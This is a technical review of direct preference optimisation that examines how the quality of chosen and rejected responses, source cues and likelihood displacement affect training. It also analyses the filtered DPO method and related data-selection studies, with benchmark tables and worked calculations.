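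A smaller beta moves the optimum much further from the reference model. Suppose a certain phrase appears in 50 per cent of the reference model's answers, 55 per cent of the chosen responses and 45 per cent of the rejected ones, and the chosen and rejected responses don't otherwise differ. With a beta of 0.1, the formula raises each ratio of chosen to rejected probability to the tenth power, and the phrase appears in 98 per cent of the best policy's answers. Developers usually stop training after an epoch or two at a small learning rate, well short of this optimum, so the formula predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

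A dataset of only same-source pairs breaks the independence assumption in another way, because the source of one response determines the source of the other. No pair compares a human-written response with a model-generated one, so adding the same amount to the implicit reward of every human-style answer would not change the loss. The data therefore contain no evidence about which style to prefer.

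### How much the quality of each column matters

According to Pan and colleagues, the formula also implies that the chosen and rejected columns don't contribute equally. Two sets of rejected responses with very different kinds of bad answer give nearly the same policy if the chosen column has hardly any of either kind. They tested this on the SFT version of the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model, using prompts from UltraFeedback and a later release of OpenAssistant. They gathered five responses to each prompt and sorted them into tiers from best to worst, using scores from a 27-billion-parameter reward model called Skywork. The table shows the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on different combinations of these tiers.

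| Chosen / rejected | OpenAssistant prompts | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| Low / worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| Medium / worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| High / worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| Best / worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| Best / low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| Best / medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| Best / high | 19.6 | 33.6 |

On UltraFeedback, raising the quality of the chosen response from low to best adds 10.7 points, while lowering that of the rejected response from high to worst adds 2.9. The pattern is weaker elsewhere. Pan and colleagues say that scores rise steadily on every benchmark as the chosen responses improve, but on UltraFeedback the school mathematics score falls from 79.3 to 78.6 before rising to 80.4. On OpenAssistant, every combination lowered the score for following precise instructions, from 74.3 before DPO to at most 72.7 afterwards.

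Improving the chosen response while the rejected one stays at the worst tier also widens the quality gap between them. Pan and colleagues therefore built more UltraFeedback datasets in which the gap stayed about the same as the chosen responses improved. Better chosen responses raised the win rate from 24.3 to 33.0 when the gap was about 3.5 points on Skywork's scale, and from 21.3 to 28.4 when it was about 1.4.

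The cleanest test of the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses kept the chosen responses the same and changed only the rejected ones. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points raised the win rate by 1.4 points, and widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 raised it by 0.8. Pan and colleagues also report larger gains of 3.0 and 4.6 points from a wider gap, in a comparison they describe as holding chosen quality constant. But the average score of the chosen responses also rose in that comparison, by 1.4 and 0.6 points, so the wider gap explains only part of those gains.

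### Why these scores don't compare human with model text

Volunteers wrote most OpenAssistant responses and models wrote all those in UltraFeedback. It is tempting to conclude from the table that model text is better training material, since the best UltraFeedback combination reaches 36.5 and the best OpenAssistant one 20.9. But the experiment differs between the two in several other ways:

- UltraFeedback supplied 41,633 prompts after filtering and OpenAssistant 4,603, about a ninth as many, and the prompts themselves were different.
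- Pan and colleagues added responses from Mistral models to have enough for five tiers. A "best" response to an OpenAssistant prompt may therefore be a Mistral model's, and the paper does not break the tiers down by author.
- Skywork, a model, decided what counted as good. It gave the best tier an average of −3.00 on OpenAssistant and −0.93 on UltraFeedback, so the chosen responses differed in measured quality as well as in authorship.

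The added Mistral responses could also have created a source cue. If Skywork tended to score them above the volunteers' answers, authorship would predict the label even within OpenAssistant. A clean test would change only who wrote the responses and keep the prompts, the number of pairs and the response quality, as judged by people, the same.

### When DPO almost becomes imitation

Suppose the chosen responses stay fixed, perhaps because people wrote them, while the current policy keeps generating new rejected ones. Pan and colleagues proved that DPO then behaves almost like SFT on the chosen responses. The argument starts from the gradient, in which each pair has the weight $\sigma(-m)$. When beta is small, the margin $m$ stays near zero and the weight stays near one half. The rejected responses then contribute, on average,

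$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\, 1=0$$

because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. Pushing down a model's own random samples, all with equal force, has no net effect. What remains is the SFT gradient on the chosen responses, multiplied by $\beta/2$, and a weaker term that holds the policy near the reference model.

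The approximation is best early in training. Log-ratios are sums over all the tokens in a response, so they can reach 50 or more, which moves the weight far from one half even with a beta of 0.1.

Online DPO, which used freshly generated rejected responses, scored nearly the same as SFT on the same chosen responses. Their win rates on UltraFeedback were 37.6 and 35.8. Online DPO was ahead in nine of the ten comparisons across both datasets, mostly by less than one point. Both methods did worse on several benchmarks than offline DPO, which used the same chosen responses and the worst available rejected ones. Offline DPO scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, compared with 58.0 for online DPO and 57.1 for SFT. On MMLU, a multi-subject knowledge test, the scores were 64.8, 62.0 and 61.6. Well-selected rejected responses can therefore improve results beyond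 those of SFT alone, which qualifies the paper's emphasis on chosen responses.

### Learning from weak chosen responses

Pan and colleagues argue against expecting a policy to become much better than its chosen responses. The formula supports this in the special case where the rejected responses come from the reference model and beta is 1, because $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ then cancels $\pi_r$ and the best policy is exactly the distribution of chosen responses. With a beta of 0.1, the same data give a policy proportional to $\pi_c^{10}/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{9}$, which overshoots that distribution by exaggerating whatever is more common in the chosen responses than in the reference model's writing.

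Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, propose that such overshooting can be useful because a model can improve by learning the difference in quality, or delta, between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They first tested this by counting bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B used an average of 5.9 per answer. SFT on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, a difference unrelated to quality, raised it to 81.1, with almost every word a heading. Reversing the labels lowered it to 1.1, and pairs with three headings on each side left it almost unchanged at 6.1.

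The same mechanism can improve ability. Geng and colleagues filtered UltraFeedback so that all the responses came from models weaker than the ones being trained. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on the chosen responses lowered the average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5. They then trained the Tulu 3 SFT model, which Pan and colleagues also used, on pairs that no judge had ranked. A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters wrote every chosen response, and one with 1.5 billion wrote every rejected response. The average over 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4. Training on Tulu 3's own preference data, for which GPT-4o had judged the output of much larger models, gave 63.0.

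A proof for a simple classifier suggests why this works. Training moves the student along the difference between two teachers, which points partly towards the right answer as long as the chosen teacher is more accurate. The teachers' mistakes also affect the direction, but when the classifier has many parameters, they are mostly unrelated to the student's mistakes and so rarely make them worse. The argument relies on the teachers' mistakes being more or less random, whereas a source cue pushes the student in the same direction in every pair.

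The quality of the chosen responses still mattered somewhat. Geng and colleagues trained on all 21 pairings of seven Qwen models. The gains grew with the difference in quality up to about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Chosen responses from a model much weaker than the student helped less, but improving them beyond the student's own level added little. Pan and colleagues found larger benefits from better chosen responses, mostly on AlpacaEval. Their weakest UltraFeedback pairs, in which a low-quality response was chosen over the worst one, still doubled the win rate from 12.7% to 25.8%. The two papers report different benefits from improving the chosen responses, but both show that weak ones can help.

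It is less clear what the model learns from the difference on reasoning tasks. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had a single 4-billion-parameter model write both responses to mathematics problems, so authorship could not explain the labels. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on four sets of pairs, including one in which the preferred answer was always wrong and the rejected one right. All four sets raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. They conclude that much of the signal comes from the quality of the reasoning steps. But some of the gain may come from training on worked solutions, whichever one is marked as better. Geng and colleagues' experiments on general ability did not show this effect. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to a smaller model's, its average score rose to 64.3, and when they reversed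 the labels, it fell to 63.2.

### When style predicts the label

Labelling responses by which model wrote them is cheap, but it turns every stylistic difference between the two models into a source cue. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how informative such a cue is. Let $p_c$ be the share of the chosen model's responses that have some feature, such as bullet points, and $p_r$ the share for the rejected model. Someone who sees only that feature can guess the label with an accuracy of

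$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{1}{2}\,\lvert p_c-p_r\rvert$$

If 70 per cent of one model's answers and 30 per cent of the other's have bullet points, guessing the source from bullet points alone is 70 per cent accurate. More data doesn't help, because the new pairs have the same bias. An overall average can also hide the problem. If the model that wrote the chosen responses uses more bullet points than the other for code and fewer for mathematics, the differences may cancel across the dataset, but a policy can distinguish code from mathematics and learn a different shortcut for each.

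Curci and colleagues took the prompts from a preference dataset built for a small OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They generated new responses with one fixed pair of models at a time, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data raised the OLMo 2 model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points, while training on the fixed pairs lowered it by an average of 0.1 points. Yet the fixed pairs looked better during training, because the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one about 27 per cent more often than on the original data. One would expect this if the policy was learning to tell which model wrote each response.

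The responses were easy to tell apart. In one pairing, the chosen response was longer 82 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent in the original dataset. For two pairings, Curci and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 11 formatting features of answers to mathematics problems, leaving out length. It ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83 per cent of the time for one pairing and 100 per cent for the other.

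This evidence is indirect, since nobody removed the formatting differences and trained again. Curci and colleagues instead drew responses from nine models, still without a judge, so that no single style was always chosen or always rejected. Average gains grew for three of the four models they trained, for example from 0.8 to 2.0 points for Gemma 2 2B, but stayed well below those from the judged data.

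Geng and colleagues had found that a fixed pair worked as well as judged data, including for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model (55.0 and 54.8). The two studies used different generators, students and benchmarks, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues combined both kinds of pair and found that the gains were complementary.

Both responses in each of these pairs come from models, but the accuracy formula applies equally when people write either the chosen or the rejected responses. Even if the writers' styles vary, headings are a strong cue to the source when almost none of the writers use them and the model nearly always does.

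### Responses that appear in neither column

For a response absent from both the chosen and rejected columns, the ratio in the DPO formula is zero divided by zero. Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem states that a training step leaves the probability of such a response unchanged, but the proof avoids the undefined ratio by making a strong assumption. It assumes that training can adjust each response's log-ratio independently, so only the log-ratios of responses in the dataset receive a gradient. In a real model the log-ratios are linked, so adjusting one can change others.

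Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a nearly identical theorem and then test it. After one training step on a single pair, the probabilities of unrelated responses had hardly changed, as the theorem predicts. But a response similar in meaning to the chosen one had become noticeably more probable, which the theorem rules out. After one step on a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses had become less probable.

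Kim and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't need the table-like assumption. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, one can multiply the probabilities of all responses in the dataset by the same factor and distribute the remaining probability among other responses in any way without changing the loss. In the three-answer example, one could halve the probabilities of H, M and B and give the other half to a fourth answer that nobody had compared with them, whether that answer is excellent, meaningless or dangerous.

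### When the chosen response becomes less probable

During DPO training, the chosen responses can become less probable on average even as the loss falls. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the lost probability moves to responses as good as the chosen one, such as a paraphrase, but the probability can also move to responses with the opposite meaning.

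They produced both outcomes with one-word answers to a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement. After training on "Yes" over "No", Llama 3 8B's probability for "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but the probability shifted to variants such as lowercase "yes". After training on "No" over "Never", OLMo 1B's probability for "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most.

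A language model represents each token as a vector, and tokens with related meanings tend to have similar vectors. DPO pushes the model in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Because "No" and "Never" share a negative meaning, subtracting one from the other removes much of it, and the remaining direction may align better with "Yes" than with "No".

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure of similarity from the model's hidden embeddings, the vectors it computes after reading the prompt and each successive part of a response. Write $H_c$ for the sum of these vectors over the chosen response and $H_r$ for the sum over the rejected one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

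$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums, which is large when they point the same way. In tests on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, groups with higher scores had larger falls in the probability of the chosen responses. In the groups with the lowest scores, that probability rose. Counting how many edits would turn one response into the other did not predict displacement.

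Displacement can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model being trained, and labelled refusal as better than compliance whenever a pair contained both. The models already refused most of the prompts, so both responses were refusals in more than 70 per cent of pairs. Training on these pairs with DPO still lowered the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, and that of a smaller Gemma model from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent.

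A related problem can arise when both responses are strong. Geng and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 SFT model on pairs with a chosen response from a 72-billion-parameter model and a rejected response from a 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The Tulu model got worse, and both responses lost probability during training. The researchers suggest that when both responses are much better than the model's own, lowering their probability suppresses good behaviour.

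Researchers have proposed many changes to the loss. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected response in some cases. It also describes DPO-Positive, an earlier method that stops the chosen response from losing probability. The problem remains open, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it critical.

Pairing responses from different sources can also reduce displacement, but it risks introducing cues that reveal the source of each response. Two samples from one model are often similar, which encourages displacement, while responses from different sources usually contrast more. When Razin and colleagues trained on human-labelled responses from a diverse set of models to the same kind of unsafe prompt, the chosen responses became more probable and refusal rates did not drop. The diversity of sources may not be the only reason, because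 the labels also differed from those in the self-generated dataset. But the result suggests that pairs can contrast strongly without one source always supplying the chosen response.

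## Filtered DPO: discarding pairs the model can already beat

If poor chosen responses make DPO less effective, a developer with a mixed dataset can try to remove them. Morimura and colleagues propose filtered direct preference optimisation (fDPO), which compares each chosen response with a new response from the policy and discards the pair if the new one scores higher. They had in mind datasets whose writers differ in skill, or that supplement a small amount of human writing with cheaper model text.

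### The algorithm

fDPO adds a reward model and a filter to the usual sequence:

1. Fine-tune the language model on example responses (SFT).
2. Train a reward model on the preference pairs. These are the same pairs that DPO will use, so this step needs no extra labels.
3. Before each epoch (a full pass through the data), sample one response from the policy for every remaining prompt. Score it and the pair's chosen response with the reward model. If the new response scores higher, delete the whole pair.
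4. Run DPO for one epoch on the remaining pairs, then return to step 3.

fDPO removes pairs permanently. It uses the new response only as a threshold for filtering and does not train on it, whereas online DPO trains on newly generated text that a reward model has judged. Morimura and colleagues argue that fDPO therefore depends less on the reward model's accuracy. A scoring error can remove a good pair or keep a bad one, but it can't turn a bad new response into a training target.

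Suppose the prompt is "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", and the reward model scores the chosen response at 0.8 and the rejected one at −0.4. The policy's new responses might score as follows.

| Before epoch | Policy's new response | Chosen response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | Keep the pair |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | Keep the pair |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.8 | Delete the pair |

DPO trains on this pair in the first two epochs only. The rejected response's score makes no difference at any point.

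Each decision rests on a single sample, so a pair can be discarded by chance. If the policy's scores on this prompt before training are normally distributed with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, about 12 per cent of its answers will beat the chosen response's 0.8. The pair could disappear before the first epoch, even though its chosen response is well above the policy's average. Even if the policy never improved, the pair would have only a 38 per cent chance of surviving eight rounds.

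### Why filter on the chosen response

A preference dataset can contain unhelpful pairs that mark a good response as rejected or a poor response as chosen. Morimura and colleagues consider the first kind fairly harmless, because a prompt has many good answers and suppressing one leaves the others. They consider the second kind more serious, because probabilities sum to one, so raising the probability of a poor response lowers that of other responses.

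They support this with a proposition about a single training step. Write $g_c$ and $g_r$ for the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities, and $k$ for the learning rate times beta times the pair's weight. For a small step,

$$\Delta \log \pi(y_c) \approx k\big(\lVert g_c\rVert^2 - \langle g_c, g_r\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi(y_r) \approx k\big(\langle g_c, g_r\rangle - \lVert g_r\rVert^2\big)$$

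The proposition assumes that the two gradients have about the same length and are nearly at right angles. The two log-probabilities then change by the same amount in opposite directions. A response's probability changes by roughly its current probability times the change in its log-probability, so if the chosen response is $\delta$ times as probable as the rejected one, its probability changes $\delta$ times as much. Morimura and colleagues state that $\delta$ generally rises above 1 during training, which would make the chosen response more sensitive than the rejected one.

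The DPO loss does not require this, however, because it does not depend on which response is more probable. If the chosen response has a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −35, $\delta$ is about 0.007, and by the proposition the rejected response is about 150 times as sensitive. Length alone can produce such gaps, because every extra token lowers a response's probability. The proposition also covers only the two exact responses in a pair, not how training on them affects similar text.

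Morimura and colleagues call their assumptions strong and tested them on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters). They sampled 16 continuations of "Let's talk about" and compared all 120 pairs. The gradients had similar lengths and were nearly at right angles to each other. But they used only one, very open prompt, and two answers to a specific question usually have more in common.

In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B with DPO on the TL;DR summaries, and the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected responses tended to fall. They also report that the rejected response often has the longer gradient. For example, if the chosen gradient has a length of 1, the rejected gradient has a length of 1.5, and their cosine similarity is 0.8, then their inner product is 1.2. The chosen log-probability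 therefore changes by 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 units and the rejected one by 1.2 − 2.25 = −1.05. The margin grows as intended because the rejected log-probability falls about five times as much, but the chosen response also becomes less probable.

Shared wording is one cause. On short sentiment labels with GPT-2 small, Yuan and colleagues found that the gradients for words common to both responses pointed in similar, sometimes almost identical, directions, while those for "positive" and "negative" pointed in opposing directions. The assumption that the gradients are at right angles is therefore least safe for pairs that differ in only a few words. The formula is also only approximate, and in some of these tests the chosen response lost probability even though the measured gradients implied a gain.

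Experiments support filtering on chosen responses better than the proposition does. In Pan and colleagues' UltraFeedback tests, improving the chosen response raised the win rate far more than worsening the rejected one. But rejected responses can also do harm. Razin and colleagues lowered refusal rates by training on pairs of refusals, where a good response was marked as rejected. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) also attributes failures of DPO to the rejected responses. Its modified loss outscored standard DPO at following precise instructions, with Qwen models of 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

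### AlpacaFarm: the model's own text at two levels of quality

The first tests of fDPO used AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating learning from human feedback, with 20,000 training prompts and 2,000 test prompts. Morimura and colleagues generated all the responses with their own SFT models, so the pairs contained no human writing. A gold reward model ranked the responses, and they built three datasets:

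- For the low-quality set, the SFT model wrote two responses per prompt, and the better one became the chosen response.
- For the high-quality set, it wrote 16 responses. The best became the chosen response, and a random one of the other 15 became the rejected response.
- For the mixture, half the prompts came from each set, with no prompt in both.

The gold model scored the chosen response higher in every pair, including the low-quality ones, so the tests concern poor text rather than wrong labels. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the chosen responses averaged 1.22 in the high-quality set and −0.24 in the low-quality set, but the average gap between chosen and rejected responses was also wider in the high-quality set, at 2.2 points against 1.2. Either difference could explain a better result on the high-quality set.

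Morimura and colleagues first compared DPO with PPO using a 160-million-parameter model. Over five runs, DPO scored lower when trained on the mixture than on the high-quality set, while PPO scored about the same on both. This makes sense because DPO has to learn from the text itself, while PPO uses the pairs only to train its reward model. A reward model can still learn what makes one response better by comparing two mediocre ones. PPO's overall scores were comparable to DPO's, so its only advantage was stability.

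fDPO eliminated the drop in performance from mixing. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with fDPO on the mixture scored about as well as one trained with ordinary DPO on the high-quality set alone, again over five runs. The 160-million-parameter model gave the same result. fDPO ran for up to twice as many epochs as DPO, but took fewer training steps in total because each epoch used fewer pairs.

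The filter can separate better pairs from worse ones without quality labels. Suppose the reward model is perfect and the policy's output distribution still matches the SFT model's. In a low-quality pair, the chosen response is the best of two samples. It survives $k$ rounds only if it also beats $k$ new samples, which happens with probability $2/(k+2)$. If the chosen response is instead the best of 16 samples, the probability is $16/(k+16)$.

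| Rounds of filtering | Low-quality pairs left | High-quality pairs left | High-quality share of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 94% | 59% |
| 4 | 33% | 80% | 71% |
| 8 | 20% | 67% | 77% |

A real policy improves during training, so filtering discards pairs faster than this. A real reward model also makes mistakes, so the separation is less clean. In the experiments, the number of remaining pairs fell roughly exponentially.

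The calculation also suggests that fDPO should help when all the pairs come from one process, because some chosen responses will still be weaker than others. On the low-quality set alone, fDPO improved the 160-million-parameter model's result by 4.1 per cent. The standard error was 1.87 per cent, so the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the gain on the mixture.

### Reward-model size, margins and filtering errors

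Using the 160-million-parameter policy, Morimura and colleagues compared reward models with 14, 70 and 160 million parameters and found that the smaller ones gave better results. This conflicts with earlier research that favoured larger reward models, and they don't explain why. They also made the policy's comparison responses less random, expecting more consistent decisions, but this brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse. They suspect the cause was a mismatch with the randomness used elsewhere in the process.

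With a margin of $\epsilon$, fDPO deletes a pair only if the new response beats the chosen one by more than $\epsilon$. This can protect good pairs from an unlucky comparison. In the carpet example, a margin of 0.3 would have saved the pair before the third epoch, because the new response was ahead by only 0.2. But larger margins generally lowered the final score, and fDPO worked best with no margin.

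The filter's errors help to explain this. Morimura and colleagues used the gold model to measure the filter's precision (the share of deleted pairs that deserved deletion) and recall (the share of pairs deserving deletion that it deleted). Larger margins raised precision but lowered recall and slowed the filtering. Since the final scores were best without a margin, keeping weak pairs seems to have done more damage than losing good ones. This might be different for a dataset much smaller than 20,000 pairs, where each good pair is harder to replace.

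Precision stayed about the same across epochs, but recall fell. The reward model does not change during training, so if it badly overrates a poor chosen response, it will probably do so again in the next epoch, and such pairs make up a growing share of the bad pairs that remain. Suppose 1,000 pairs should be deleted, but the reward model overrates 200 of them so much that they always survive. If filtering removes half of the others that remain in each epoch, recall is 40 per cent in the first epoch (400 of 1,000), 33 per cent in the second (200 of 600) and 25 per cent in the third (100 of 400).

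Training the reward model on the same pairs may add to this problem. Its training data included every chosen response, labelled as the winner, while the policy's new responses were not in that data. A reward model that had partly memorised the data would score the chosen responses too highly. Smaller models usually memorise less, which could be why they did better here, but no experiment tested this.

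### Results on Anthropic's HH data

Morimura and colleagues' closest test to a real mixture of human and model text combined 25 per cent original HH responses with 75 per cent from their own SFT model, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. The HH responses are also model-generated. The researchers trained separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, and used a 160-million-parameter reward model as the filter.

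An appendix to the paper describes this main mixture as 75 per cent original and 25 per cent generated, but the datasets' average scores show that these proportions are reversed. Chosen responses for helpfulness averaged −0.294 in the original data and −0.613 in the generated data. A mixture with 25 per cent original data should therefore average −0.533, and one with 75 per cent should average −0.374. The three mixtures in the experiment averaged between −0.532 and −0.537.

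In a second experiment, half the data was original and half generated. The table gives the mean and standard error over three runs. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the SFT model's.

| Data and share of original responses | Method | Gold reward score | Win rate against SFT model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, 25% | DPO | 1.42 ± 0.08 | 54.3% ± 1.5 |
| Helpful, 25% | fDPO | 1.94 ± 0.02 | 62.8% ± 0.1 |
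| Harmless, 25% | DPO | 2.66 ± 0.12 | 89.1% ± 0.3 |
| Harmless, 25% | fDPO | 3.20 ± 0.06 | 94.4% ± 0.5 |
| Helpful, 50% | DPO | 1.72 ± 0.03 | 57.5% ± 0.7 |
| Helpful, 50% | fDPO | 1.85 ± 0.05 | 60.2% ± 1.0 |
| Harmless, 50% | DPO | 2.74 ± 0.07 | 85.6% ± 1.2 |
| Harmless, 50% | fDPO | 3.23 ± 0.01 | 95.5% ± 0.7 |

fDPO was ahead of DPO on both measures in all four comparisons. For helpfulness, its advantage in win rate shrank from 8.5 points to 2.7 when the share of original responses doubled. A filter should matter less when there is less poor data to remove, but that explains only part of the change. fDPO's own win rate also fell, from 62.8 to 60.2 per cent, although it had more of the better data. For harmlessness the advantage grew instead, from 5.3 points to 9.9. With three runs per condition, these experiments can't show how the benefit depends on the proportions.

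The high harmlessness figures are partly due to a weak baseline. In the published examples, the SFT model often continued past its answer and wrote the user's next messages, sometimes drifting into dangerous advice, so a short evasive reply can score better. Asked about torture, the fDPO model produced one ungrammatical sentence dismissing the message, and GPT-4o rated it more harmless than the SFT model's long reply. Morimura and colleagues acknowledge that the answer also seems less helpful and suggest training on helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

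They also ran a small human evaluation on the first 50 test prompts from each part of HH. Two annotators compared the DPO and fDPO answers without knowing which was which, and preferred fDPO in 66 per cent of judgments for helpfulness and 60 per cent for harmlessness. Each percentage comes from 100 judgments on only 50 prompts, and two people judging the same pair of answers will often agree. If we count each prompt as one independent observation, the margin of error is about 13 points for helpfulness and 14 for harmlessness. The helpfulness result is still above an even split, but the harmlessness result could be chance.

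Training was slightly faster with the filter. On one A100 graphics processor, an fDPO run took about 2.5 days, including an hour to train the reward model, and a DPO run took about 2.8 days. Generating a new response for every remaining prompt takes time, but the shrinking dataset saved more time than this added.

### Which responses survive

Morimura and colleagues do not report how many original and how many generated pairs survived the filter, so it is unclear whether it removes one source more than the other. They publish only individual examples, which show that the filter deleted some pairs from each source and kept others.

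Judging by the average scores, the filter should probably have removed generated pairs faster than original ones. The gold model scored the chosen responses in the original data 0.3 points higher than the generated ones for helpfulness and 1.0 points higher for harmlessness. The generated pairs also resemble the low-quality AlpacaFarm set, because the policy starts as the same model that wrote them. Even before training, a new sample should therefore beat the better of two old ones about a third of the time. But the filter used the small reward model's scores, and nobody has published its averages for the two sources. Testing whether such a filter also favours the policy's own style is harder still, because it requires responses of equal quality.

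The examples show what kinds of pair the filter removes. Before the first epoch, it reasonably deleted an original response that offered sympathy to the owner of a destructive cat but no advice. Other deletions were less reasonable. By the fifth round, it had removed a clear original answer about the first pubs because the reward model gave a higher score to a rambling one full of apparently invented names. It had also removed a polite refusal to give out a mayor's phone number because the policy produced an almost identical refusal that scored slightly higher. Once the policy has learnt to match a chosen response, which of the two scores higher is nearly random, so the filter will probably delete the pair within a few rounds. This does little harm if the policy no longer needs the pair, but it means that a deleted response was not necessarily poor.

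The reward model also failed to penalise responses in which the policy wrote both sides of a conversation. Morimura and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for this.

### What the experiments leave open

The gold model labelled the generated pairs, the small reward model was trained on those labels, and the gold model also scored the trained policies. If it overvalues confident text, for instance, the filter will tend to keep confident responses and the evaluation will score them higher. Morimura and colleagues report no other measure on AlpacaFarm. The GPT-4o and human judgments on HH are more independent and agree on the direction of the effect, so the gains there are unlikely to come only from the gold model's biases.

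The filter ignores the rejected response, which limits it in two ways. It keeps a mislabelled pair, in which the rejected response is actually better, as long as the chosen response beats the policy's sample. It can also delete useful pairs. Geng and colleagues improved a model by training it on pairs in which even the chosen response came from a much weaker model. An accurate reward model would score the stronger model's own answers above most of those chosen responses, so fDPO would delete those pairs before DPO could learn from the contrast. The two papers' results are compatible if weak chosen responses help when the contrast is informative and hurt when better pairs are available, but neither paper tests fDPO on such data.

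It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from filtering again before every epoch. Morimura and colleagues compared fDPO with ordinary DPO, but not with a single round of filtering before training or with random deletion of the same number of pairs.

### Evidence from larger models

Direct replications of fDPO on larger models are hard to find. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, which cites fDPO as a precedent for filtering with an external reward model. Their version uses the reward model to select a fixed subset and doesn't compare the chosen responses with new samples from the policy. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on UltraFeedback and measured length-controlled win rates against each model's SFT version on AlpacaEval.

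| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 78.4 | 63.9 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 64.1 |
| 64% selected by reward model | 83.8 | 69.4 |

The random subsets show that the gain of more than five points for each model did not come merely from training on less data. So filtering with a reward model can help models several times larger than those Morimura and colleagues used, even when models wrote all the responses and nobody degraded the dataset on purpose. A selection rule that accounted for the model being trained did better still, at 87.1 and 71.5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another. fDPO partly allows for this because its threshold depends on what the policy can already write, although its reward model stays the same.

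Some evidence also supports choosing pairs repeatedly during training. In *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization*, Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) trained a small scheduler that picks half of each batch according to the policy's current state. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 40.3 to 42.2 per cent, while picking half of each batch at random lowered it to 37.5 per cent. The scheduler can pick a skipped pair in a later epoch, whereas fDPO deletes pairs for good. There appears to be no published test of fDPO's own rule, which deletes a pair once the policy's response outscores the chosen one, on any model above 2.8 billion parameters.

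## Other ways to filter a mixed dataset

fDPO keeps a pair for as long as its chosen response outscores the policy's latest attempt. A filter can also select on the quality of both responses, the gap between them, how hard the pair is for the model, how much it helps with other pairs, or simply who wrote it. Researchers have tested most of these rules on model-generated responses only. But if a filter uses any feature that differs between human and model text, it will change the mix of sources, even though authorship is not part of the rule.

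### The quality of both responses

Li and Khashabi (2025), in *SIMPLEMIX*, compared four filters on UltraFeedback, whose responses were off-policy for the Llama 3.1 8B Instruct model they trained. Each filter kept between 10 and 50 per cent of the pairs, ranked by one measure:

- Quality is the sum of the two responses' scores from the Skywork reward model.
- On-policiness is the sum of the two responses' log-probabilities under the starting model.
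- Contrast is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's.
- Dissimilarity is highest when the two responses have the least similar embeddings.

Selecting on quality gave the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 at every subset size except 50 per cent. When Li and Khashabi mixed the best 40 per cent with an equal amount of on-policy data, the model also did better than with unfiltered off-policy data. This fits Pan and colleagues' evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters most, although the quality measure here also includes the rejected response.

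The on-policiness filter would probably remove human-written pairs from a mixed dataset first, because a model usually assigns higher probability to text like its own. The quality filter would do the same if the reward model underrated human writing. A pair of two human responses would then lose points for both responses, and a cross-source pair for only one.

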